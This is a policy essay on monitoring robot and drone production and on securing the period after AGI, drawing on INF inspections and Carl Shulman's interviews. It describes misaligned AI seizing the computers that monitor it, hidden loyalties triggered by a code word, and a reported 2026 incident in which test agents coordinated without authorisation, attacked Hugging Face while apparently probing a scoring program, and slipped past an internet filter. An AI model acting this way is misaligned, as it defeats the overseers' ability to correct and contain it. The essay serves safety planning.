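The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile, allowed much closer monitoring. The United States and the Soviet Union could each keep up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's plants around the clock for up to 13 years, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*. American inspectors lived beside a missile assembly plant at Votkinsk in the Urals, and Soviet inspectors lived near a rocket motor plant in Magna, Utah. They checked what left each plant and patrolled its fence, but they couldn't go inside.

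The Votkinsk plant still made the SS-25, a permitted missile that looked like the banned SS-20. Inspectors could tell the two apart by the length of the second stage, which was 3.07 metres in the SS-25 and 2.87 metres in the SS-20. They could X-ray the railcars to measure it, and could have eight canisters a year opened.

The X-ray scanner caused the worst dispute. Monitoring began in July 1988, but the scanner wasn't ready until early 1990, and Soviet officials then objected to how it would operate. According to the On-Site Inspection Agency's *Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* (2019), a railcar carrying a missile came out on 1 March 1990 and waited for over a week under American watch. On 9 March the Soviets moved it out, and two more left without a scan. The US secretary of state protested, both governments sent experts to Votkinsk, and the scanner was working by the end of the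 month. The agency says monitoring then worked as the negotiators had intended. It ran the American inspections, so it had reason to judge them favorably, but the two countries did destroy the last of their declared missiles in May 1991, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

Resident inspectors would be affordable for large robot plants. Placing 30 at each of 20 plants would take 600 people, far fewer than the tens of thousands who would work there. A plant making 500,000 humanoids a year would ship nearly 1,400 a day, which cameras and scales at the gate could count.

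Robots would be harder to monitor than missiles in other ways. At Magna, inspectors could ignore any vehicle too small to hold a missile stage 3.68 metres long, but a dismantled humanoid could leave in the back of a van. The X-ray worked because the banned missile had a different shape from the permitted one, whereas a robot with a secret loyalty could be physically identical to one without. In an industrial explosion, many robots would stay in the factory to build more robots, so inspectors would have to be allowed inside rather than only at the gate.

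The INF arrangement also depended on two rivals that each wanted access to the other's plant. NTI's *INF Treaty* records that the treaty ended in August 2019 after the United States withdrew. A similar agreement could help if the United States and China feared each other's robots. It would help less against a coup, because the person hiding the robots might control the government that receives the inspectors' report.

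### Drones from workshops

Small drones could escape most of this monitoring, because workshops like Ukraine's can make them without large factories. Inspectors would first have to find all the workshops, and monitoring a thousand of them on the INF model, with 30 resident inspectors at each, would take 30,000 inspectors.

Monitoring drone parts would help a little. Propellers, and perhaps chips, are the parts most likely to run short, but propellers are much easier to make than reducers. A plotter who diverted 100,000 drones would also be taking well under 1% of the world's annual drone output.

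Large drones are easier to monitor than small ones. Russia concentrated production of long-range attack drones in a complex at Yelabuga that anyone can watch by satellite. Before AGI, small drones also need human crews, who might leak information about a buildout. Once robots could do the crews' work, counting robots would be more useful than counting drones.

If armies' weapons turn out to be the earlier danger, monitoring drone production would tell a country little new about its own army, because armies buy their drones openly and the legislature can read the numbers in the defence budget. The danger would come from who controls the drones.

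### Drexler's specialised machines

In *Toward deep automation*, Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, points out that mass production already relies on chains of simple machines that each repeat a single motion. He thinks it is a mistake to picture factories full of humanoids building humanoids. If a product takes 1,000 motions to make, 1,000 general-purpose robots could each make whole products side by side, or the product could pass along a line of 1,000 single-motion devices. If each device costs a hundredth as much as a robot and works ten times as fast, the line makes 1,000 times as much per dollar.

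Designing so many special machines is slow and expensive today. Drexler expects AI to take over the design work, while computer-controlled machine tools and 3D printers make the unusual parts. He cites a Chinese company whose chess-playing robot would have cost about $40,000 because of its arm. The company says it used AI in the engineering and brought the cost down to $1,000. This is one firm's claim about a toy, but it shows how quickly cost estimates for robots could go out of date.

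If Drexler is right, the number of humanoids is a poor measure of industrial power, and the reducer ceiling won't limit an industry that uses few of them. Monitors should then pay more attention to machine tools and to the plants that make production equipment. This fits Forethought's proposal to judge machinery by what it could produce.

The robot count is still useful despite his argument, because coercing people requires drones, humanoids or other machines that can leave the factory. The count shows how large a force exists now, and a count of machine tools shows how quickly that force could grow.

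A specialised production line is also harder to repurpose than a hall of humanoid robots. A line that makes washing machines can't make drones until someone replaces much of its equipment, which would normally take months and involve visible orders for new machines. But Drexler also warns that AI could make it possible to design and deploy new weapons rapidly. Specialisation gives less protection as machine tools become more flexible and the AI that designs for them improves.

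### A buildout that everyone welcomes

The public may welcome the first ten million robots. They would build houses and look after the elderly, companies would advertise how many they had made, and governments would compete for the factories. Observers could know accurately how many robots there were and still see no reason to raise an alarm.

Counting robots wouldn't show whom they would obey. Two countries might each have ten million robots, one with many independent owners and AI suppliers and the other with a single company whose model runs them all. The second country is in far more danger of a coup, but satellite images would show the same factories in both.

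Monitoring would have to record who directs the robots as well as how many there are. Fleet licences could list operators and software makers, and inspectors could check whether robots run the software their owners declared. These measures wouldn't reveal a secret loyalty inside the software, but they could show how many robots would be affected if one company's AI turned out to have one, so that investigators could begin with the largest fleets.

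### Would someone attack the factories first?

The forum post *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* makes the hopeful argument that conventional robot infrastructure "will be visible and attacked before completion". On this view, a hostile AI would need something much harder to see, such as nanotechnology.

The post itself describes ways a buildout could escape detection. If every household already owned a robot, AI would not need a suspicious buildout. AI might also rule a country through human puppets, build robots there for perhaps a year, and put much of the industry underground. However, the post says an industry comparable in size to the world economy would be hard to hide.

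Nuclear programmes offer a test of whether governments attack threats they have detected. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 when states targeted nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007. But states often considered an attack and held back. The United States decided against bombing China's programme in the early 1960s and North Korea's in 1994, and India called off a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at the last minute.

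Fuhrmann gives several reasons for such restraint. An attack may start a larger war or bring international condemnation, and it is less likely to succeed if the target has many sites. Iraq and Syria each had one essential plant when Israel struck. Twenty robot factories and hundreds of parts suppliers would be far harder to destroy, and a thousand workshops harder still. In 1991, American bombers missed some Iraqi nuclear sites because the United States didn't know they existed or where they were.

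Other work gives more weight to fear. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps studied attacks that states carried out or seriously considered between 1941 and 2000. They found that states accept serious consequences if they feel threatened enough, and that the prospect of retaliation or condemnation doesn't deter them. According to an analysis in Good Authority, states usually attack nuclear programs only in countries they have already fought, and most attacks came during wars. These studies predate the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025, which also followed years of hostility.

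A robot factory would usually look less threatening than a secret reactor because it has many peaceful uses. A country's allies would be especially unlikely to bomb its factory, so stopping a coup in a friendly democracy would be left almost entirely to that country's own institutions.

Yelabuga is a hard case for the forum argument. The weapons plant there is visible, and Ukraine, which its weapons hit, has strong reason to destroy it. Ukraine carried out airstrikes in Tatarstan throughout 2025, according to the Intelligence Studies Project's *ISP Tearline Team Reports on Russia’s Construction of Defense Towers* (2026). Russia put up defensive towers near the plant and kept expanding it. A great power could do more damage than Ukraine, whose long-range weapons are limited, but visibility and a determined enemy don't guarantee that a factory will be stopped.

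### What a warning should set in motion

If observers have only four months, governments need to decide beforehand what to do. The dispute at Votkinsk took a month to settle even though a treaty was in force, inspectors were at the gate and both governments were eager to save the agreement.

A legislature could instead fix the steps in advance. If a company bought far more reducers than its declared robots needed, it might have one week to explain why and let inspectors in. If it refused, suppliers would have to stop delivering key parts and machine tools. A plant making 500,000 humanoids a year uses about 250,000 planetary reducers a month, so production would soon stop unless the plant had a large stock of them. If robots were already resisting the authorities, the next step would be to cut power to the plant and its charging stations. Military force would come last, partly because it is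 the hardest step to reverse if the alarm is false.

The robot industry might double every year for good commercial reasons, so false alarms will be common. The first responses to an alarm should therefore be light enough for an honest company to bear. A week of inspections is a nuisance, but a month without parts could ruin a small manufacturer, so a court should be able to lift a suspension of parts supplies quickly.

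Inspectors shouldn't report only to the head of government, who might be the plotter. They could warn the legislature, the courts and a foreign partner at the same time, so that no single office could suppress the warning. More than one of these bodies could also have the power to stop deliveries.

Cutting off parts works only while the factory buys them from someone else. Once AI-run industry makes its own reducers and machine tools and generates its own power, a government would have little left to withhold. The trigger should therefore depend on both how many robots an industry has and how much of its supply chain it controls. A company that began to make all its own parts with robot labour should face inspection even if its fleet was still small.

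## What has to be secured in the first months and years after AGI?

A government can stop a robot buildout by withholding parts and electricity, but only while people still supply them. Even once AGI makes AI labour abundant, people will go on running most factories, power plants and armies until there are enough good robots. The more careful growth estimates put this period at about three to six years, but it would be much longer if Lee's doubts about robot hardware are right.

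Safeguards matter most early on, when AI still needs people for nearly all physical work. Even then, AI could be making choices that are hard to undo, such as how the next AI systems work and whose commands the first automated factories accept.

### What people can still withhold

People have several kinds of leverage during the interval, and they would lose each at a different time.

| What people can withhold | Who can withhold it | What ends the leverage |
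|---|---|---|
| Computing power and electricity | Data centre staff and grid operators | AI has its own power plants and machines to guard them |
| Parts and machine tools | Suppliers and customs officers | AI-run industry makes its own |
| Physical work | Factory workers, mechanics and miners | Robots can do every essential task |
| Force | Soldiers and police | Machines can replace or defeat them |
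| Legal permission | Legislators, judges and regulators | Nobody enforces their decisions |

Shutting down data centres would be the fastest way to stop a misaligned AI. Carl Shulman, a researcher known for detailed scenarios of how AI might transform society, points out in Patel's 2023 podcast interview *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* that giant data centres are few and easy to find. People could physically destroy them as long as the AI had no base of its own and did not control human society. He therefore expects a misaligned AI to stay hidden at first if it can.

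This leverage is weaker if the AI can make threats of its own. Shulman's example is an AI that has designed a pathogen able to kill most people. Designing one takes far less equipment than building an army. A government that discovered the AI's aims might then hesitate to attack its servers, and might accept the AI's promise of good treatment instead.

Workers would lose much of their leverage before robots could do all the work. Suppose a drone factory employs 1,000 people and robots take over 95% of the work. The remaining 50 could still stop production by walking out. But the owner would need only 50 loyal people, and could pay each of them 20 times as much without increasing the original wage bill.

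People also have to know that they need to use their leverage. In Shulman's main scenario, nobody knows this. The AI appears to behave well, so people build it more data centres, robots and military hardware. The first sign of trouble comes when a largely automated army disobeys an order.

If armies automate before AGI, people will have less leverage when AGI arrives, because fewer soldiers could refuse an order. People would still control most of the power supply and the factories, so they could eventually stop the automated forces, but perhaps not before a coup plotter had used them to take the capital.

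### Why computer security is the earlier defence

Shulman argues that an AI able to direct robots against people would already have escaped its controls. Developers who saw an AI turn robots on people would train it not to, so an AI that does this openly must have found a way to stop them from correcting it.

The tools for correcting AI are software. One program adjusts the AI during training, others monitor its actions, and researchers are developing more that examine its internal workings for signs of deception. An AI that took over the computers running these programs could change what the programs do and report. Shulman thinks people could lose at this point, perhaps without noticing, and that everything afterwards might seem to go well. People should therefore put computer security ahead of defences against robots.

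Without copying itself anywhere, the AI could take over the servers it already runs on, or leave hidden flaws in the software when its developers ask it to help design the next version. Patel compares this with a demonstration in which Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed how a programmer could build a secret login into a system that many people trust.

Protecting model weights from theft is a related but separate job, because even good protection against theft would do nothing about an AI that had taken over its own data centre. A very large model is hard for a thief to run. Shulman considers one whose weights take up 80 terabytes. Leading chips in 2023 had 80 to 160 gigabytes of fast memory, so holding the whole model in that memory would take 500 to 1,000 of them. But storage is cheap, so a thief could keep the file until enough chips were available, or use it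 to train a smaller model with some of the same skills.

The argument is strongest for misaligned AI that a company trains for civilian work. It doesn't cover a coup in which the AI obeys its owner, because that AI is still under its owner's control. It is also weaker for military AI, because an army trains its weapons to attack people. An attack alone wouldn't show that training had failed, so the army would have to notice that the weapons were fighting for the wrong side.

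The argument also doesn't show that anyone can make the computers secure. Shulman himself thinks that cybersecurity is much worse than physical security. He suggests measuring it by training an AI to break out of its restrictions on an isolated computer and make a blue banana appear on the screen. If the banana appears, the restrictions have failed, even if nobody understands how. Developers can then strengthen the restrictions and try again, although an AI that failed to break out in this test might still succeed against a real data centre, which has many more weak points.

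### Two years instead of two months

In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman said that having two years instead of two months for some work on preventing misalignment could make an enormous difference. He expects AI to progress fastest once it can do AI research itself, which is also when it could first pose a serious threat of takeover.

Some alignment work can't happen earlier, because some dangerous behaviour may appear only in AI close to human ability. Researchers would have to find the behaviour, work out its cause, change the training and test the result. If each round takes a month, two months allow two rounds and two years allow 24. AI could speed up parts of this, but people would still need time to check the results, and researchers couldn't learn in a week how a system behaves over six months, however much AI labour they had.

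Shulman told Patel that a delay of a year or two would clearly be worth it if it could avert a 10% risk of catastrophe. He sees no reason to rush except competition.

For the same reason, Shulman was sceptical of early pauses and didn't sign the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training more powerful models. He thinks a pause does more good when AI is more capable and progress is faster, and that clear evidence of danger will make politicians more willing to act. In a voluntary pause, the most careful companies also lose some of their lead, so the least careful gain influence. He would look more favourably on a binding agreement among all the great powers.

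This is a good reason to save political support for a later pause, but by the time the evidence is clear, the companies will be richer and the AI may be better at hiding what it is doing. A government that plans to pause late therefore needs the legal power and technical means to do so well in advance.

A pause in AI training would be worth more if it also covered military automation and the factories that make robots. If companies stop training AI for two years but the number of robots keeps doubling every year, there will be four times as many robots at the end, and people will have less leverage than when the pause began.

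### What must be ready before AI designs factories or weapons

An AI that designs a factory may also choose the control software and decide who can override it. If the AI is misaligned or secretly loyal to someone, it could build the same problem into every machine the factory makes. Developers should therefore have good grounds to trust the AI before they give it this work.

Those grounds will be hard to get, because a secret loyalty may stay hidden until the AI receives a code word. In Shulman's example, a contractor says the word and the US military's AI starts working for the contractor. Checking the code and training data wouldn't reliably reveal such a loyalty, just as even Russia and China, he says, can't find every flaw in a product like Windows. Detailed records of how developers made the AI would help, because a saboteur would have more chances to slip up.

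Developers could still use AI that they don't fully trust. Shulman would rather split a problem among many less capable systems than give it all to one brilliant system, because each of the weaker systems would find it harder to plan sabotage while doing its part. An AI from another company could then check the designs. Checking an argument is often easier than coming up with it, so a weaker AI that cross-examines a stronger one may catch some of its lies. All of this takes longer, so developers will probably do it only if they have time to spare.

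The data centres need protection from their own staff as well as from hackers. A company could require two people to approve any change to a model's training, and could store the record of changes on machines that the model can't access. Governments could make both measures a condition of military contracts.

Countries also need rules on who may order a military buildout. Armies normally need money from the legislature to buy weapons, which gives legislators a veto. A company that already owned AI-run factories could get around this veto by making a million robots with its own money and offering them to the president in a crisis. A law could require the legislature's approval for any armed robot force above a certain size, whoever pays for it, and make the approval expire after six months.

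Shulman suggests that setting the rules for powerful AI should require broad agreement, perhaps a supermajority. He mentions the US Federal Election Commission, which includes members of both main parties, as an existing example of shared supervision. But the commission has often deadlocked. A deadlock over whether to start a buildout is fairly safe because nothing happens, but a deadlock over whether to stop one is dangerous because the buildout continues. So starting a buildout should require agreement from several bodies, while any one of them should be able to halt it temporarily.

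Finally, somebody must be able to slow AI down without switching off everything that depends on it. By the time a government wants to halt AI research, hospitals and power grids may be using the same data centres. Operators could separate research from these services in advance, so that they could cut the computing power for research and leave the services running.

A government could also require companies to spend more of their AI budgets on safety. Shulman raises the possibility of requiring 50% or 90%. If a company's AI does the work of a million researchers, raising safety's share from 1% to 50% would increase safety work from the equivalent of 10,000 researchers to 500,000, and would cut work on making the AI more capable by about half. Companies would have an incentive to relabel ordinary research as safety, so the government would need people who could tell the difference.

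### Forethought's safeguards against coups

Computer security could prevent a takeover by misaligned AI and still leave a president or chief executive in full control of obedient machines. Forethought's coup report recommends several safeguards against this, four of which directly concern automated force.

| Safeguard | Who could enforce it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI that follows the law | Legislatures, through military contracts and independent audits | The law may be unclear in a crisis |
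| Several military suppliers | Legislatures and procurement officials | Suppliers may rely on the same AI model |
| No single commander of a decisive share | Legislatures, courts and the commanders themselves | All the commanders may answer to the plotter |
| Shared access to the best AI | Developers, or legislatures through licences and contracts | More people could misuse it |

Law-following AI would refuse to help with a coup, as a loyal soldier might. Shulman adds that refusing isn't enough if a plotter can reprogram the AI, so it should also resist illegal attempts to change it. Since a misaligned AI could abuse its freedom to resist changes, it would be safer to control those changes from outside the AI. The machines could be designed to accept new software only with digital keys from, for example, the defence ministry, a court and a committee of the legislature.

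Someone also has to decide what military AI should do when the authorities disagree. Shulman notes that in Latin America, presidents have often clashed with congresses while the courts were divided, and the army ended up choosing a side. He wants rival political factions to examine how the AI would respond in such cases and jointly approve its principles. They are more likely to agree before a crisis than during one, when each side knows which answer would help it.

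A less obvious drawback of buying from several suppliers is that it raises the chance that part of the force is compromised. Suppose each supplier has a 5% chance of hiding a secret loyalty in its robots. With one supplier, there is a 5% chance that the whole force is compromised. With three independent suppliers of equal size, that chance falls to about one in 8,000, but the chance that at least a third of the force is compromised rises to 14%. Davidson thinks a tenth could be enough for a coup if the rest stood idle, so having several suppliers helps most if the other robots will defend the government.

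Davidson's figure also implies that each commander would have to control less than a tenth of the force, so an army would need at least eleven commanders. The army would then again include people who could stop a coup by refusing orders, but only if the president couldn't bypass them or replace them all in one afternoon. The robots would have to reject orders that didn't come through their own commander, and the law would have to slow down replacements.

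Shared access means a small group can't keep the most capable AI to itself. If only the president's office has it, legislators and judges may be unable to understand what the president is doing in time to object. Developers could host the AI on their own servers and let legislators and judges use it there, so sharing it wouldn't create more copies of the weights to steal. But a developer could then secretly give an opponent a weaker AI or cut off their access. Outside auditors would have to check that everyone was getting the same AI.

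These safeguards would also be useful if armies' weapons become dangerous before AGI arrives, especially the limit on commanders, which doesn't depend on how intelligent the weapons are. Legislatures could adopt most of the safeguards now, but the head of government often has the most to lose from them and great influence over whether they become law.

### The attack on Hugging Face

An incident in 2026 was an early test of how well AI companies can contain their own systems. From 11 to 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

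According to OpenAI's August incident report, the company found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible for the attack. That was a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. A week would be a long delay if the agents had been altering the systems that monitor them.

The attack supports Shulman's view that computer security is an early weak point, and it shows that large numbers of agents can coordinate without permission. But it is poor evidence that the agents wanted power, because METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked. The agents had no robots, and OpenAI could still contain them once it knew what was happening.

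### The pauses that followed

OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

OpenAI imposed a longer list of restrictions in September. On the 20th, an agent in one of its training runs got past an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional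 safeguards. It also shelved the October release of a new model, according to Reuters.

So leading companies can stop valuable work at short notice, which some sceptics doubted they would ever do. But OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and what would count as safe enough to restart. The August pause lasted weeks, not years, and competitors didn't have to join it. None of the pauses tested whether a government could stop a company that wanted to continue.

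### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate its pace and for countries to cooperate. Anthropic committed on its own to admitting outside evaluators. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match that commitment.

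Evaluators inside a company could see things that outsiders can't, such as an unexplained change to a model's training or an executive who keeps overriding the security staff. Their value will depend on details that a pledge doesn't settle, including whether they have access to the most capable internal models and whether they can warn a legislature or court without asking the company first. They also won't be much use against the chief executive if the company can dismiss them at will.

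On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and NDTV Profit reports that nobody can enforce it in court.

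An auditor and a board committee could make it harder for an executive to build a secret loyalty into the company's AI. The accord offers less protection against a president. Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it, and an overseer who depends on the president is badly placed to stop a president's coup. A legislature could partly fix this by making the audits compulsory and requiring the auditors to report to the legislature as well.

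### Safeguards that rivals may drop

Companies and countries may give up safeguards if they think a competitor is about to overtake them. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but in February 2026 it changed its policy so that it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026).

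Shulman describes the same pressure between countries in the interview with Patel. A country with a lead of a year or two can put off building a robot army that might later overthrow its government. If a rival catches up, the first country's leaders may decide that waiting is too risky. They might also authorise a huge civilian robot industry, and AI that controlled the industry could use it to make weapons.

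Rivalry threatens some safeguards more than others. A company that protects its model weights also protects its lead, so competition gives it a reason to spend more on security. Training robots to refuse illegal domestic orders does little to weaken an army on the battlefield. Slowing down puts a developer at the greatest disadvantage, so a leader only two months ahead may abandon that safeguard first. Shulman therefore prefers an international agreement on the pace of progress. Failing that, he would prefer a race with a clear leader, who could spend six or twelve months on safety without being overtaken. He thinks a close race between companies would be the worst case.

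### Is the agenda too vague to act on?

One objection is that "secure the period after AGI" doesn't tell anyone what to do. A campaigner for a weapons treaty can point to a draft text and a list of states that support it, but securing the period after AGI involves computer security, constitutional law and military procurement, and nobody is in charge of all three.

Much of this agenda can be made specific by turning it into tests. One team could train a hidden loyalty into an AI, and auditors could try to find it. A government could hold a drill to see whether data centre staff can cut off a research cluster within an hour of a court order. A legislator could ask the defence ministry how many armed machines one officer can command without a second approval, and propose a limit. People can run all of these tests before AGI and could fail them, which suggests that the agenda has some content.

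A law that takes effect "after AGI" would lead to arguments about when it starts. Legislators could use measurable triggers instead. For example, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. A rule could apply once that share passed 50%. But Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and a company that wanted to avoid the rule could change how it measured the share, so an outside body would have to do the measuring.

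The objection is hardest to answer for trustworthy AI. No test can yet show that a very capable AI has no hidden loyalty or aim, and Shulman doesn't claim to have one. A rule to use only trustworthy AI would therefore be close to meaningless. It would be more useful to list what an AI must not do until there is a test, such as approving its own successor or writing the software that controls who can command a weapon.

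### Could later AI do the work better?

Another objection is that AGI will soon be better than people at computer security, law and alignment research, so effort now is mostly wasted. Shulman's views partly support this. In 2023 he put the chance of a forcible AI takeover at one in four or one in five. Much of his hope of avoiding one rested on AI doing alignment research that people had neglected, because people can check far more findings than they could make themselves.

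But he gave good preparation about as much credit as this last-minute help, which also depends on that preparation. If the AI has already taken over the computers that monitor it, its research on how to monitor AI is worthless. Someone has to secure those computers beforehand, using methods that don't rely on the AI's honesty.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the intelligence explosion*, reach a similar conclusion about a much wider range of problems. They think AI could bring a century of technological progress in a few years, and with it a rapid series of decisions that are hard to reverse. They argue that people can't always leave these challenges to later AI and should start preparing now.

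Most of the urgent work on automated force is institutional. AI could draft a good law on robot armies in seconds, but legislators would still have to debate it and courts would still have to hear challenges to it. Limits on leaders also get harder to pass with time. A president who has no robots might accept a law against having sole command of them, but would be giving up a lot of power by accepting it after acquiring 100,000.

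Some technical work is urgent too. Companies need secure servers and tests for sabotage before the first AGI exists, because they may use it to design its successor within weeks. Other work, such as finding flaws in robot software or working out which factory orders look suspicious, can probably wait, because AI may well become better at it than people.

Legislators could therefore leave many of the methods to later AI, but they should settle early who may use that AI and who checks its answers. If they put this off, the company or official who controls the best AI will probably decide for them.
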